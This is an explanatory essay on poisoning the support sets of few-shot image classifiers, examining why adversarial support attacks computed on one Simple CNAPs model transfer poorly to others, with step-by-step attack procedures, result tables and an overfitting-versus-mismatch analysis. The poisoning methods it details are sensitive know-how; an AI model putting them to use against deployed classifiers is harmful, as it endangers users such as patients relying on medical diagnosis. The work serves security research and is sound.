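# Why adversarial support sets transfer poorly between few-shot learners: attack overfitting or model mismatch

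## Few-shot learning and attacks on its training examples

Few-shot learning trains classifiers to pick up a new task from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary deep network needs a large labelled dataset to classify images, whereas a few-shot learner has already trained on many small tasks and can learn a new one from perhaps five images per class. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) mentions clinical risk assessment, glaucoma diagnosis and the identification of skin diseases as uses. In each of these, a confident mistake could harm a patient.

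An attacker who can alter those few pictures can ruin the predictions that follow, with changes a person would hardly notice. Oldewage and colleagues showed this on the model they had used to compute the changes, but the same changes did much less harm to a very similar model. This surprised them, because adversarial images made for ordinary classifiers often work on other models too. They considered whether the attack had overfitted to the data or model it was built on, or whether the two models differed too much. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a few-shot learner turns pictures into a classifier, and at what point the attacker interferes.

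### Episodes and meta-learners

The unit of few-shot learning is the episode, a small classification task such as telling apart five species of bird. The learner adapts to the task from a support set, which might contain five labelled photographs of each species, or 25 in all. The adapted classifier must then label a query set of further photographs of the same species, and the experimenter scores its answers against the known labels. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) used tasks of this shape, called "5-way 5-shot", with 15 query images per class, or 75 in all. Guessing at random would get a fifth of them right.

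Training consists of many such episodes. In each one, the experimenter draws some classes from a large dataset, splits their images into a support set and a query set, lets the model adapt to the support set, and then updates the model based on its errors on the query set. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, credit this practice to earlier work on matching networks and say that it makes training resemble the situation at test time. At test time, the model adapts to a support set of new classes without further training.

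A model trained this way is called a meta-learner. The meta-learner $g$ maps a support set $S$ to task parameters $g(S)$, and the classifier $f(x, g(S))$ assigns a label to a query image $x$. Once training has fixed $g$, the classifier depends on the task only through the support images, and in most modern systems this dependence is smooth enough to differentiate.

Meta-learners differ in what $g$ does. MAML, a widely used method, takes a few steps of gradient descent on the support set from a learned starting point. The prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues do something much simpler. A feature extractor $h$ turns each image into a vector, and $g$ averages the vectors of each class:

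$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} h(x_i)$$

Here $S_k$ is the part of the support set with label $k$. The classifier then compares a query image $x$ with every class average and predicts the class whose average is nearest. The probability of class $k$ is proportional to $\exp(-d(h(x), c_k))$, where $d$ is a distance.

### How Simple CNAPs adapts

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from one meta-learner, Simple CNAPs, which Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019) derived from an earlier system, CNAPs, in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*. Simple CNAPs also classifies by distance to class averages, but it first adjusts the feature extractor to the task. The extractor is a ResNet18, a standard image network of moderate size, whose main weights stay fixed after ordinary training on ImageNet. A second network, the set encoder, condenses the whole support set into a single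 summary that does not depend on the order of the images. An adaptation network uses this summary to compute the values of the FiLM layers inside the ResNet. A FiLM layer replaces a feature map $F_i$ by $\gamma_i F_i + \beta_i$, so it can amplify, shift, reverse or switch off a feature. *FiLM* (2017), a paper on visual reasoning, introduced these layers. *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the FiLM values make up under 0.7 per cent of the parameters in the original CNAPs. The adaptation needs one forward pass and no gradient steps.

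A support image therefore affects the final classifier in two ways. It contributes to the average of its own class. It also contributes to the summary of the whole support set, and through the FiLM values it changes the features of every support and query image in the task, whatever their class. Switching off the FiLM layers removes the second effect and leaves only the class averages.

Bateni and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class's support images scatter in each direction, and their main claim is that this choice improves accuracy. Oldewage and colleagues instead describe their version of Simple CNAPs as using plain Euclidean distance. With the Mahalanobis version, an attacker could distort the estimated scatter as well as the averages, so results for the two versions may not match exactly.

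### Small changes and how attackers find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. Attacks usually limit its size with a number $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel may change from its original value. Papers differ a good deal on what counts as small. Xu and colleagues allow 8/255 on photographs, about 3 per cent of the pixel range. Oldewage and colleagues define their scale so that $\epsilon = 0.1$ means a change of up to 10 per cent of the range in either direction, and they run experiments at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. By that definition, a limit of 1.0 lets any pixel take any value. They call 0.3 "mostly imperceptible", which seems generous for changes about ten times as large as those Xu and colleagues allow.

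Within the limit, attackers usually search by projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark for testing defences. For an ordinary classifier with parameters $\theta$ and loss $L$, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction, uses the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ to bring any pixel beyond the limit back within it, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, here it increases the loss. It finds an image near the original with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, and a different random start may lead to a different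 result.

### The joint support attack

Applying this procedure to a query image spoils one prediction, but applying it to the support set can spoil every later prediction, because they all depend on $g(S)$. Attacks on training data are called poisoning. In the few-shot case, the attacker poisons the support set when someone gives the trained meta-learner a new task, and leaves the meta-learner's original training alone.

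The joint support attack, which Oldewage and colleagues call adversarial support poisoning or ASP, needs a support set with images $x$ and labels $y$, and a second batch of labelled images from the same classes, $x^*$ and $y^*$. This second batch is the seed query set. The attacker looks for changes $\delta$ to the support images that solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x^*, g(x+\delta,\, y)),\, y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

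The labels stay correct throughout, as does the seed query set, which is used only to measure the damage.

1. Add random noise within the limit to the support images under attack.
2. Let the meta-learner adapt to the altered support set, which gives a classifier.
3. Compute that classifier's loss on the seed query set.
4. Differentiate the loss back through the classifier and then through $g$, down to the pixels of the support images.
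5. Move all those pixels one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the limit and to valid brightness values.
6. Return to step 2, for 50 or 100 rounds.

Step 4 is what sets the method apart. By the chain rule, the gradient for a support image $x_i$ has two factors,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi}\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \psi = g(S)$$

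and the second of them describes how the meta-learner's adaptation responds to that image. With MAML this factor is awkward, because the adaptation consists of gradient steps and the attacker has to differentiate through those too. With Simple CNAPs, where adaptation is a forward pass, ordinary backpropagation does the job.

Each image's step is computed from the same adapted classifier, so how it changes depends on the current state of the other images. Two photographs of a wren could both push the wren average toward the finch average while the finch average moves toward the wrens'. Or the whole set could shift the FiLM values until the features that separate the species weaken. Such coordination doesn't have to be designed by hand. It emerges if it raises the loss, and Oldewage and colleagues describe the images as "colluding".

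An attacker wants to lower accuracy on future queries, which are not available in advance. Oldewage and colleagues therefore test each poisoned support set on up to 50 further query sets that share no images with the seed query set, and they report accuracy on the seed set and the further sets separately. Their support sets can hold up to 500 images, more than an attacker could plausibly control, and in most experiments they alter only a fraction of the images, such as a fifth or a half.

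Their claim that this is, to their knowledge, the first poisoning attack on trained few-shot classifiers overlooks Xu and colleagues, who in 2020 altered the support images of trained meta-learners by differentiating through the adaptation step. The oversight is understandable, because the literature on poisoned support sets was still thin when *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) surveyed it. The two attacks differ in one way that matters for overfitting. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker has no query images and instead maximises the loss on the clean support images, hoping that the damage carries over. They also cap the number of altered images, at between one and ten out of 25 in most of their tests, and choose them greedily, each time adding the image whose alteration does the most damage.

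### The swap attack

To judge whether all this is worth the trouble, Oldewage and colleagues compare it with a much cruder baseline. The attacker lets the meta-learner adapt once, to the clean support set, and then leaves the resulting classifier as it is. Against this fixed classifier the attacker perturbs each seed query image separately:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x^*+\delta,\, g(x, y)),\, y^*\big)$$

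This is the ordinary adversarial attack, with the same limit $\epsilon$ and the same projected gradient steps. The attacker then uses the perturbed query images, with their true labels, as support images for the same task. The learner adapts to them, and its performance on unseen query images measures the harm.

The search for these images did not take into account their effect as training data, but the class averages suggest why they might still work. A wren photograph that the classifier mistakes for a finch has features close to the finch average. Adding it to the support set with the label "wren" moves the wren average towards the finch average. With enough such images, the averages end up in the wrong places.

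Oldewage and colleagues nevertheless expected the joint attack to be clearly stronger. The swap attack computes its perturbations against one classifier, but moving the perturbed images into the support set changes the FiLM values and averages, which produces a different classifier. Each image is also perturbed only to cause its own misclassification, whereas the joint attack optimises a whole support set for its effect on a whole batch of queries. The swap attack does need less computation, because its gradients don't pass through $g$. On the model used to compute the attacks, the joint attack was much stronger, as expected.

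They expected the joint attack to keep its advantage after a change of model as well, at least a mild one, because it targets the way the learner adapts. If two learners adapt in the same way and differ only in the feature extractor, an attack on the adaptation should keep some of its advantage over one designed without regard to adaptation.

### Surrogate, target and the size of the damage

The surrogate is the model on which the attacker computes the attack, with full access to its gradients. The target is the model that later adapts to the poisoned support set. The attack is white-box if the two are the same model; if they differ, its effect on the target is called its transfer. Real attackers rarely have access to the target's internals, so whether an attack is a practical danger depends on how well it transfers.

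Raw accuracies do not compare well across models, because some models are better than others to begin with. Oldewage and colleagues therefore report the relative accuracy drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = 100\% \times \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attack}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

In one of their experiments, on tasks from the image collection CIFAR-100, the surrogate's accuracy without an attack is 54.5 per cent and one target's is 40.1 per cent. If an attack lowered both by 20 points, the relative drop would be 37 per cent for the surrogate and 50 per cent for the target. The weaker model would look more affected by the same loss of points, so relative drops are best read alongside the raw accuracies.

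The measure also does not adjust for chance. In the task with five birds, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent is doing no better than guessing, yet its relative drop is only 67 per cent. A larger drop means the poisoned support set has made the classifier systematically wrong.

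## The result that needs explaining

### Damage on the surrogate

Two years before the transfer results appeared, Xu and colleagues measured how much a few altered support images can hurt a meta-learner. They attacked MAML on 5-way 5-shot tasks from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With one gradient step of adaptation, MAML scored 63.3 per cent on clean support sets. Altering one of the 25 support images reduced accuracy to 48.2 per cent, altering five reduced it to 25.6, and altering ten reduced it to 16.2, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. With ten gradient steps, accuracy was slightly higher, at 66.5 per cent on clean support sets and 22.8 per cent with ten altered images.

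These averages cover only tasks on which MAML's clean accuracy was above 55 per cent, because Xu and colleagues excluded those it had failed to learn. As a control, they added random noise within the same limit to ten images, and accuracy was 62.2 per cent. The harm therefore came from the computed pattern and had little to do with poorer picture quality.

On handwritten characters, their attack also worked against prototypical networks and SNAIL, a learner that reads the support images as a sequence. They then altered images of one class to disrupt recognition of another. This greatly impaired SNAIL but hardly affected prototypical networks, which makes sense because each class average depends only on that class's images. Simple CNAPs should be more vulnerable to this cross-class attack because of its FiLM layers. All these attacks were white-box, so they didn't show how the altered images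 would affect a different model.

A 2021 workshop paper by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, introduced the joint attack and proposed a form of adversarial training as a defence. Oldewage and colleagues presented the transfer results in 2022 at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a NeurIPS workshop on empirical falsification.

The 2022 paper starts with a white-box test of Simple CNAPs on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that draws tasks from many image collections and varies the number of classes and images between tasks. The attacker alters a fifth of the support images in every class, with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The table gives average percentage accuracy for five of the ten collections that Oldewage and colleagues report.

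| Image collection | Clean | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, unseen queries | Swap attack, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC 2012 (ImageNet photographs) | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |

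On ILSVRC 2012, the joint attack reduces accuracy on unseen queries by 72 per cent in relative terms, compared with 18 per cent for the swap attack. The joint attack is the most effective on all ten datasets, though its relative drop is smallest on the sketches and digits. On CIFAR-100, the swap attack removes more than half of the accuracy, so it is still a respectable baseline.

Some of the joint attack's damage is specific to the seed query set. On ILSVRC 2012, the attack lowers accuracy by 50.7 points on the seed queries and by 37.4 points on unseen ones, so about three quarters of the damage carries over to new images of the same classes. The attack loses much more of its effect when the model changes.

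Oldewage and colleagues also say that the attack can push accuracy below chance. This is true on the seed queries. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes, so guessing would get at least 10 per cent right, but the attacked classifier gets 1.6 per cent. On unseen queries it gets 13.5 per cent, which could be above or below chance depending on how many classes the tasks contained.

### Transfer to other feature extractors

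Oldewage and colleagues tested transfer by keeping the type of learner fixed and changing the feature extractor. Every model is a Simple CNAPs classifier working on tasks from CIFAR-100. The surrogate uses ResNet18 A with its FiLM layers switched on. One target uses the same network with FiLM switched off. The other target uses ResNet18 B, a separate network that they trained on the same data under similar conditions, without FiLM.

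They computed both attacks on the surrogate in three settings, each harder for the attacker than the one before:

- Scenario A: $\epsilon = 1.0$, with every support image altered.
- Scenario B: $\epsilon = 0.3$, with every support image altered.
- Scenario C: $\epsilon = 0.3$, with half of the support images altered.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with the relative accuracy drop in brackets.

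| Feature extractor | Scenario | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 A with FiLM (surrogate) | A | 52.4 | 3.6 (93%) | 2.9 (94%) |
| | B | 54.2 | 3.2 (94%) | 4.9 (91%) |
| | C | 54.5 | 3.6 (93%) | 6.6 (88%) |
| ResNet18 A, FiLM off | A | 48.7 | 4.7 (90%) | 3.9 (92%) |
| | B | 50.2 | 4.6 (91%) | 4.0 (92%) |
| | C | 50.5 | 32.7 (35%) | 28.2 (44%) |
| ResNet18 B, no FiLM | A | 38.6 | 4.9 (87%) | 4.6 (88%) |
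| | B | 39.1 | 10.2 (74%) | 9.0 (77%) |
| | C | 40.1 | 28.9 (28%) | 29.9 (25%) |

In Scenario A everything transfers, but the changes are so large that anyone looking at the pictures would notice them. Scenario C is the closest of the three to a realistic attack, and there the joint attack loses most of its effect on ResNet18 B:

$$\text{surrogate: } \frac{54.5 - 3.6}{54.5} = 93\% \qquad \text{ResNet18 B: } \frac{40.1 - 28.9}{40.1} = 28\%$$

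The swap attack does much the same:

$$\text{surrogate: } \frac{54.5 - 6.6}{54.5} = 88\% \qquad \text{ResNet18 B: } \frac{40.1 - 29.9}{40.1} = 25\%$$

The failure to transfer looks even worse when compared with the white-box test. On CIFAR-100, altering a fifth of the images with $\epsilon = 0.05$ cut the attacked model's accuracy to 7.7 per cent. In Scenario C, the attacker may alter half of the images and change each pixel six times as much, but ResNet18 B still classifies 28.9 per cent correctly.

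Most of this loss occurs without any change to the network's main weights. Switching FiLM off in ResNet18 A lowers clean accuracy by only four points, but it cuts the relative drop from the joint attack from 93 to 35 per cent. On the separately trained ResNet18 B, the drop is only slightly smaller, at 28 per cent. The swap attack never differentiates through the adaptation step, but its relative drop also falls, from 88 to 44 per cent with FiLM off and to 25 per cent on ResNet18 B. This may be partly because it still computes its gradients through a network whose features FiLM has adjusted, so its perturbations target those features.

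Accuracy also jumps between Scenario B, where the attacker alters all of the support images, and Scenario C, where the attacker alters half. The scenarios differ in no other way, and the change makes almost no difference on the surrogate. On ResNet18 A without FiLM, however, accuracy under the joint attack rises from 4.6 to 32.7 per cent. The attack therefore transfers almost perfectly to this target when it controls the whole support set, but badly when half of the images are clean.

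The class averages suggest a simple explanation. If half of a class's images are clean, the average moves only half as far as it would with every image altered. That may still be enough on the surrogate. On another model the same perturbations probably move the features less, so half the movement would be too little. In that case the attack is already weaker in Scenario B, but the accuracies are too close to zero to show it. ResNet18 B gives some support for this, since its accuracy under the joint attack rises from 4.9 per cent in Scenario A to 10.2 per cent in Scenario B, with every image still altered.

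### Two puzzles

Oldewage and colleagues describe two separate results as a single finding of poor transfer. Both attacks do far less damage to another model than to the surrogate. The joint attack is also no better than the swap attack on another model, although it was stronger on the surrogate.

Both attacks lose force when transferred, and the joint attack also loses its lead over the swap attack. An explanation of one result need not explain the other. If the images in a joint attack depend so closely on each other that a small change of model destroys their combined effect, that would explain the lost lead. It would not explain why the swap attack also weakens, since its images do not depend on each other in this way. If instead the two feature extractors respond to different details of an image, any perturbation computed on one would have little effect on the other. Both attacks would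 then weaken, but it would take a further argument to show why the joint attack weakens more, because the target is still a Simple CNAPs classifier, the kind of learner the joint attack was designed against.

The distinction also affects what counts as a remedy. Oldewage and colleagues then tried several ways of improving transfer, and judged them mainly by whether the joint attack outperformed the swap attack. By that standard, a change that made both attacks much stronger on the target would count as a failure, even though it would reduce the loss of force.

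The evidence that the attacks lose force in Scenario C is hard to dispute, since the relative drops shrink by about half or more for both attacks on both targets. The CIFAR-100 figures show less clearly that the joint attack loses its lead, since its lead is small or absent even before transfer. In Scenario C it leads by only three points on the surrogate, 3.6 against 6.6 per cent, because both attacks bring accuracy close to zero. In the white-box test on the same dataset, with smaller changes to fewer images, it led by 17 points. In Scenario A the swap attack is slightly ahead even on the surrogate. The lost lead is convincing because it recurs in the experiments on remedies, some of which start from a much wider gap on ImageNet tasks.

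The joint attack's lead reverses in one case, ResNet18 A without FiLM in Scenario C. Accuracy there is 32.7 per cent under the joint attack, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±2.0, and 28.2 ± 1.3 per cent under the swap attack. The intervals do not overlap, so the swap attack does more harm here even though it takes less compute. Oldewage and colleagues say more cautiously that the joint attack may do "a little worse". On ResNet18 B the joint attack does more harm by one point, which is well within the uncertainty.

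The loss of effectiveness in transfer looks surprising because ordinary adversarial images transfer well, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the swap attack. Ordinary adversarial images only have to fool the target as queries, whereas the swap attack uses them as support images. Oldewage and colleagues do not report whether their swap images still fool ResNet18 B when used as queries. If they do, the attack loses effectiveness when those images are used as support images to corrupt a new classifier.

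### How large the changes are

A failed attack matters more when the attacker was allowed to make larger changes. The changes allowed in Scenarios B and C are large by the standards of this literature, but Oldewage and colleagues leave their exact size unclear. They scale pixel values to between −1 and 1 and equate $\epsilon = 0.1$ with 10 per cent of that range, which is a change of 0.2. However, their written algorithm clips the change at $\epsilon$ itself, which would allow only 0.1, or 5 per cent of the range.

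So $\epsilon = 0.3$ means a change of up to 30 per cent of the range on the first reading and up to 15 per cent on the second. On the common scale of 0 to 255, these are about 77 and 38 brightness levels, whereas Xu and colleagues allowed 8 on photographs. The published step sizes don't show which reading is correct, because 100 steps are enough to reach the limit either way. The two attacks can still be compared with each other, as both work under the same limit, but anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or compare its numbers with those from other papers needs to know which reading is correct.

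With changes this large, some of the damage on the target may have nothing to do with transfer. Noise of 8 levels did almost nothing to MAML, but noise of 38 or 77 levels on half of the support images could well lower accuracy without any attack. The tables of Oldewage and colleagues include no control with random noise of this size. If random noise alone produced a relative drop of 20 per cent on ResNet18 B, then the drops of 28 and 25 per cent in Scenario C would mean that almost nothing specific to either attack had survived. The loss of force would then explain the lost lead on that model, since two attacks that act as little more than noise should do about equally well.

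### Replications and related results

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the transfer experiment. The original figures come from only one type of learner, and the CIFAR-100 test uses only one surrogate and two targets. Oldewage and colleagues mention attacks on MAML, prototypical networks and the original CNAPs "with similar outcomes", but they give no figures and don't say whether those outcomes include transfer.

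Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, ran what they called transferability tests, in which they changed the task but kept the model fixed. They altered all five support images of one class to make the classifier misjudge that class, and drew new examples of the other classes at every step of the optimisation. The finished images remained highly effective in new tasks with new queries, but the success rate fell when they added the stored perturbations to fresh images of the attacked class. An altered support set can thus remain effective in a new task, at least when the attacker has prepared for such a change and the model stays the same.

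*Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) provides the nearest later evidence on what happens when the model changes. A backdoor attacker wants the classifier to work normally except on images that carry a hidden trigger. A poisoned support set computed on one feature extractor failed to plant a working backdoor in others, while a set computed on several extractors together did much better. This is a similar loss of effectiveness in another kind of support-set attack, but not a replication, because the backdoor attack and the joint attack have different goals.

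Transformers that learn from examples in their input provide a looser parallel, since those examples act roughly as a support set. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that attacks meant to make one transformer predict a chosen wrong value sometimes failed on another with the same architecture and training recipe but a different random seed. This is a harder test than the one used on Simple CNAPs, because attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer generally transfer less well than attacks that accept any error. Still, it shows that two models can be at least as alike as ResNet18 A and B and respond differently to the same poisoned examples.

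Researchers working on defences have had less reason to study transfer. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), for example, assumes an attacker who knows all the data and the full model and can alter a limited number of support samples in any way. A guarantee against such an attacker holds regardless of how well attacks transfer between models, which may partly explain why no one has followed up on the transfer experiment.

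## What overfitting means here and how it differs from mismatch

Oldewage and colleagues name overfitting and mismatch as possible causes of the poor transfer, but define neither. They borrow "overfitting" from ordinary machine learning, where a model that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones. They use "mismatch" to mean that the two feature extractors may arrange the same images so differently that the classifiers have different boundaries between classes.

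When an attack works on one model but fails on another, the failure alone can't show whether the cause is overfitting or mismatch. The attack overfit if the attacker could have chosen a different perturbation of the same size that harmed both models. The cause is mismatch if the models are too different for any perturbation of that size to harm both.

### Three kinds of attack overfitting

While computing a joint support attack, the attacker holds three things fixed: the seed query set $Q_0$, the clean images $C_0$ that share the support set with the altered ones, and the surrogate's weights $\theta_0$. Let $h(\delta; Q, C, \theta)$ be the harm that a perturbation $\delta$ does, measured as the rise in loss on a query set $Q$ after a learner with weights $\theta$ adapts to the altered images together with $C$. The attacker looks for

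$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} h(\delta;\, Q_0, C_0, \theta_0)$$

and the result may suit $Q_0$, $C_0$ or $\theta_0$ too well. In each case, the overfitting appears as a gap between the harm under the conditions of the optimisation and the average harm on fresh draws.

For the seed queries, the gap is

$$G_Q = h(\hat\delta;\, Q_0, C_0, \theta_0) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[h(\hat\delta;\, Q, C_0, \theta_0)\big]$$

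where the fresh draws $Q$ are other images of the same classes. This is the only gap that Oldewage and colleagues measured directly. In their white-box test, it ranged from 5.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 17.1 points on a collection of flower photographs. The swap attack has no such gap, because it never optimises the loss on a separate set of queries.

For the clean companions, the gap is

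$$G_C = h(\hat\delta;\, Q_0, C_0, \theta_0) - \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[h(\hat\delta;\, Q_0, C, \theta_0)\big]$$

and the fresh draws $C$ contain as many clean images of each class as $C_0$ did. An attack can come to depend on its companions because each class average mixes altered and clean images. An attacker who knows where the clean ones lie needs to push the altered ones only just far enough to carry the average over a boundary. Oldewage and colleagues suspect that the set encoder in Simple CNAPs adds to this dependence. They did not place finished images among new companions to find out. Tan and colleagues came closer when they reused altered images of one class alongside new images of the others. In Scenarios A and B, where the attacker alters every support image, there are no companions to overfit.

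For the surrogate's weights, the gap is

$$G_\theta = h(\hat\delta;\, Q_0, C_0, \theta_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[h(\hat\delta;\, Q_0, C_0, \theta)\big]$$

and the fresh draws $\theta$ come from new runs of the surrogate's training recipe, with the same architecture, data and procedure but a different random start and order of examples. ResNet18 B is the closest published approximation to such a draw. It lacks the surrogate's FiLM layers, though, so its results mix the effect of new weights with that of a changed design.

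The attacker averages over a batch of seed queries but uses only one set of companions and one set of weights. If attacks overfit the way models do, the gaps for companions and weights should therefore be harder to keep small than the gap for queries.

Only $G_\theta$ compares different models. New queries or new companions can't directly explain why the attack does less harm to ResNet18 B than to the surrogate, because Oldewage and colleagues tested both models on unseen queries and with the same support sets. The companions may still matter indirectly. ResNet18 B turns the same clean pictures into different vectors, which could disrupt a finely tuned attack much as new pictures would.

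"Overfitting" has another meaning in work on few-shot backdoors. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* applies the term to the victim model, which overfits its few examples by learning either the benign features or the trigger but not both.

### Mismatch and the shared perturbation

A gap measures how much of the attack's harm disappears on fresh draws, but it doesn't show whether the attacker could have avoided that drop. Some gap is normal after any optimisation, because the attacker picked the perturbation for its high score under one set of conditions.

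Mismatch, by contrast, is a property of a pair of models and does not depend on the attack used. It means that, for a given support set and limit $\epsilon$, no perturbation within the limit harms both models, so a better optimiser would not help. If a perturbation that harms both does exist, but the optimiser returned one that harms only the surrogate, the failure is overfitting.

Research on ordinary classifiers uses similar ideas. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines a "common weakness" of several models by two properties: the loss is flat around the adversarial image, and the image is close to a local optimum for each model. This definition describes a good shared perturbation but doesn't establish whether a given pair of models has one. Ordinary image classifiers often seem to have one, since *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples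 and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that adversarial images computed on four models together transferred almost perfectly to a fifth.

### An example with two pixels

An image with two pixels is enough to show the difference. Suppose that a perturbation $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ has length 1 and that its effect on the surrogate is $\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$, so the surrogate's weights are $(1, 2)$. The effect is largest when the perturbation points in the same direction as the weights:

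$$\hat\delta = \frac{(1,2)}{\sqrt5} \approx (0.45,\ 0.89), \qquad \text{effect on the surrogate} = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$$

Now suppose the target has weights $(1, 0)$, so it responds only to the first pixel. The same perturbation has an effect of only 0.45 on it. The direction $(1, 0)$ would have had an effect of 1 on both models, but an attacker who sees only the surrogate has no reason to choose it, because its effect on the surrogate is less than half as strong. This is overfitting, because a shared perturbation exists and the optimiser did not find it.

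The next table compares this target with two others. In every row, direction $(1, 0)$ has an effect of 1 on the surrogate.

| Target's weights | Effect of the surrogate's best attack on the target | Effect of direction (1, 0) on the target | Largest possible effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2.24 |
| (−1, −2) | −2.24 | −1 | 2.24 |

With weights $(-1, -2)$, the target responds in exactly the opposite way to the surrogate. Any perturbation that harms one helps the other, so the attack fails to transfer purely because of model mismatch. This target is as easy to harm as the surrogate, but only with perturbations that an attacker working on the surrogate would avoid.

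In the middle row, direction $(1, 0)$ harms both models, although they look mismatched. The target's weights are at right angles to the surrogate's, so the surrogate's best attack has no effect on the target. In general, if two linear models have weights of equal length with an angle $\alpha$ between them, the best compromise direction lies halfway between the weights and achieves a share $\cos(\alpha/2)$ of the largest possible effect on each model. That share is 71 per cent at 90 degrees, 26 per cent at 150, and zero only at 180.

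Taken literally, then, the criterion would count almost every failed transfer between linear models as overfitting, so it needs to require a minimum amount of harm. If a perturbation must have at least half of the largest possible effect on each model, two linear models are mismatched once the angle exceeds 120 degrees. Deep networks are not linear, but the criterion needs a minimum for them too, since a perturbation that lowers the target's accuracy by one point is hardly a successful attack.

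### Why the target's own susceptibility matters

For the target with weights $(1, 0)$, the effect falls from 2.24 on the surrogate to 0.45, a loss of 1.79. This target is harder to harm than the surrogate. No perturbation of length 1 can have an effect above 1 on it, so 1.24 of the loss was unavoidable. A better choice of direction could have recovered the remaining 0.55.

The same accounting works for any pair of models. Let $h_s$ and $h_t$ be the harm to surrogate and target, $h_t^{\max}$ the most harm that any perturbation within the limit can do to the target, and $b$ the most it can do while keeping at least a harm $\tau$ on the surrogate. As long as the surrogate's best attack itself reaches $\tau$,

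$$h_s(\hat\delta) - h_t(\hat\delta) = \underbrace{h_s(\hat\delta) - h_t^{\max}}_{\text{difference in susceptibility}} + \underbrace{h_t^{\max} - b}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{b - h_t(\hat\delta)}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the example splits into 1.24 for susceptibility, 0 for mismatch and 0.55 for overfitting. The split depends on $\tau$. If the attack must keep an effect of at least 2 on the surrogate, the best choice is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has an effect of 0.8 on the target. Mismatch then accounts for 0.20 and overfitting for 0.35. Even with this stricter requirement, giving up a tenth of the effect on the surrogate nearly doubles the effect on the target.

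Working out any of the three parts for a real pair of models requires $h_t^{\max}$, but the tables of Oldewage and colleagues contain no attack computed on ResNet18 B itself. The results in Scenario B show that the network is not robust in general, but it is unknown how far a direct attack could lower its accuracy in Scenario C. If a direct attack would leave 5 per cent accuracy, the transferred attack, which leaves 28.9 per cent, is much weaker, and overfitting and mismatch have a large gap to account for. If it would leave 25 per cent, the transferred attack is already close to the strongest possible.

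Oldewage and colleagues attacked ResNet18 A directly on ImageNet tasks with FiLM switched off. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the joint attack lowered its accuracy from 52.1 to 20.1 per cent, a relative drop of 61 per cent. With FiLM on, the white-box test on ImageNet produced a larger relative drop, 72 per cent, from much smaller changes to the images. This is partial evidence that switching FiLM off makes the network harder to harm, in which case part of the apparent loss in transfer is a difference in susceptibility. The comparison is rough because the published tables don't give the share of images altered in the direct attack.

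A direct attack also gives only a lower bound on $h_t^{\max}$, because projected gradient descent can miss the strongest perturbation. It seems to have missed it here at $\epsilon = 0.3$, since the direct attack on the same network at $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowered accuracy further, to 16.0 per cent, and every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.3.

### Where the distinction blurs

Suppose an attacker trains a network, computes an attack on it, and tries the attack on a second network trained by the same recipe from a different random start. The second network is a new draw from the distribution that defines $G_\theta$, so any drop in harm from the first to the second counts towards $G_\theta$ and looks like overfitting to the first network's weights. But if no single perturbation strongly harms both networks, the drop is mismatch by the criterion, even though the recipe is the same.

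These descriptions are compatible, because the gap measures the loss and the criterion determines whether a better attack could have avoided it. The loss counts as overfitting only if the gap is large and a better attack was available. ResNet18 A and B come close to this case, so their similar training doesn't rule out mismatch.

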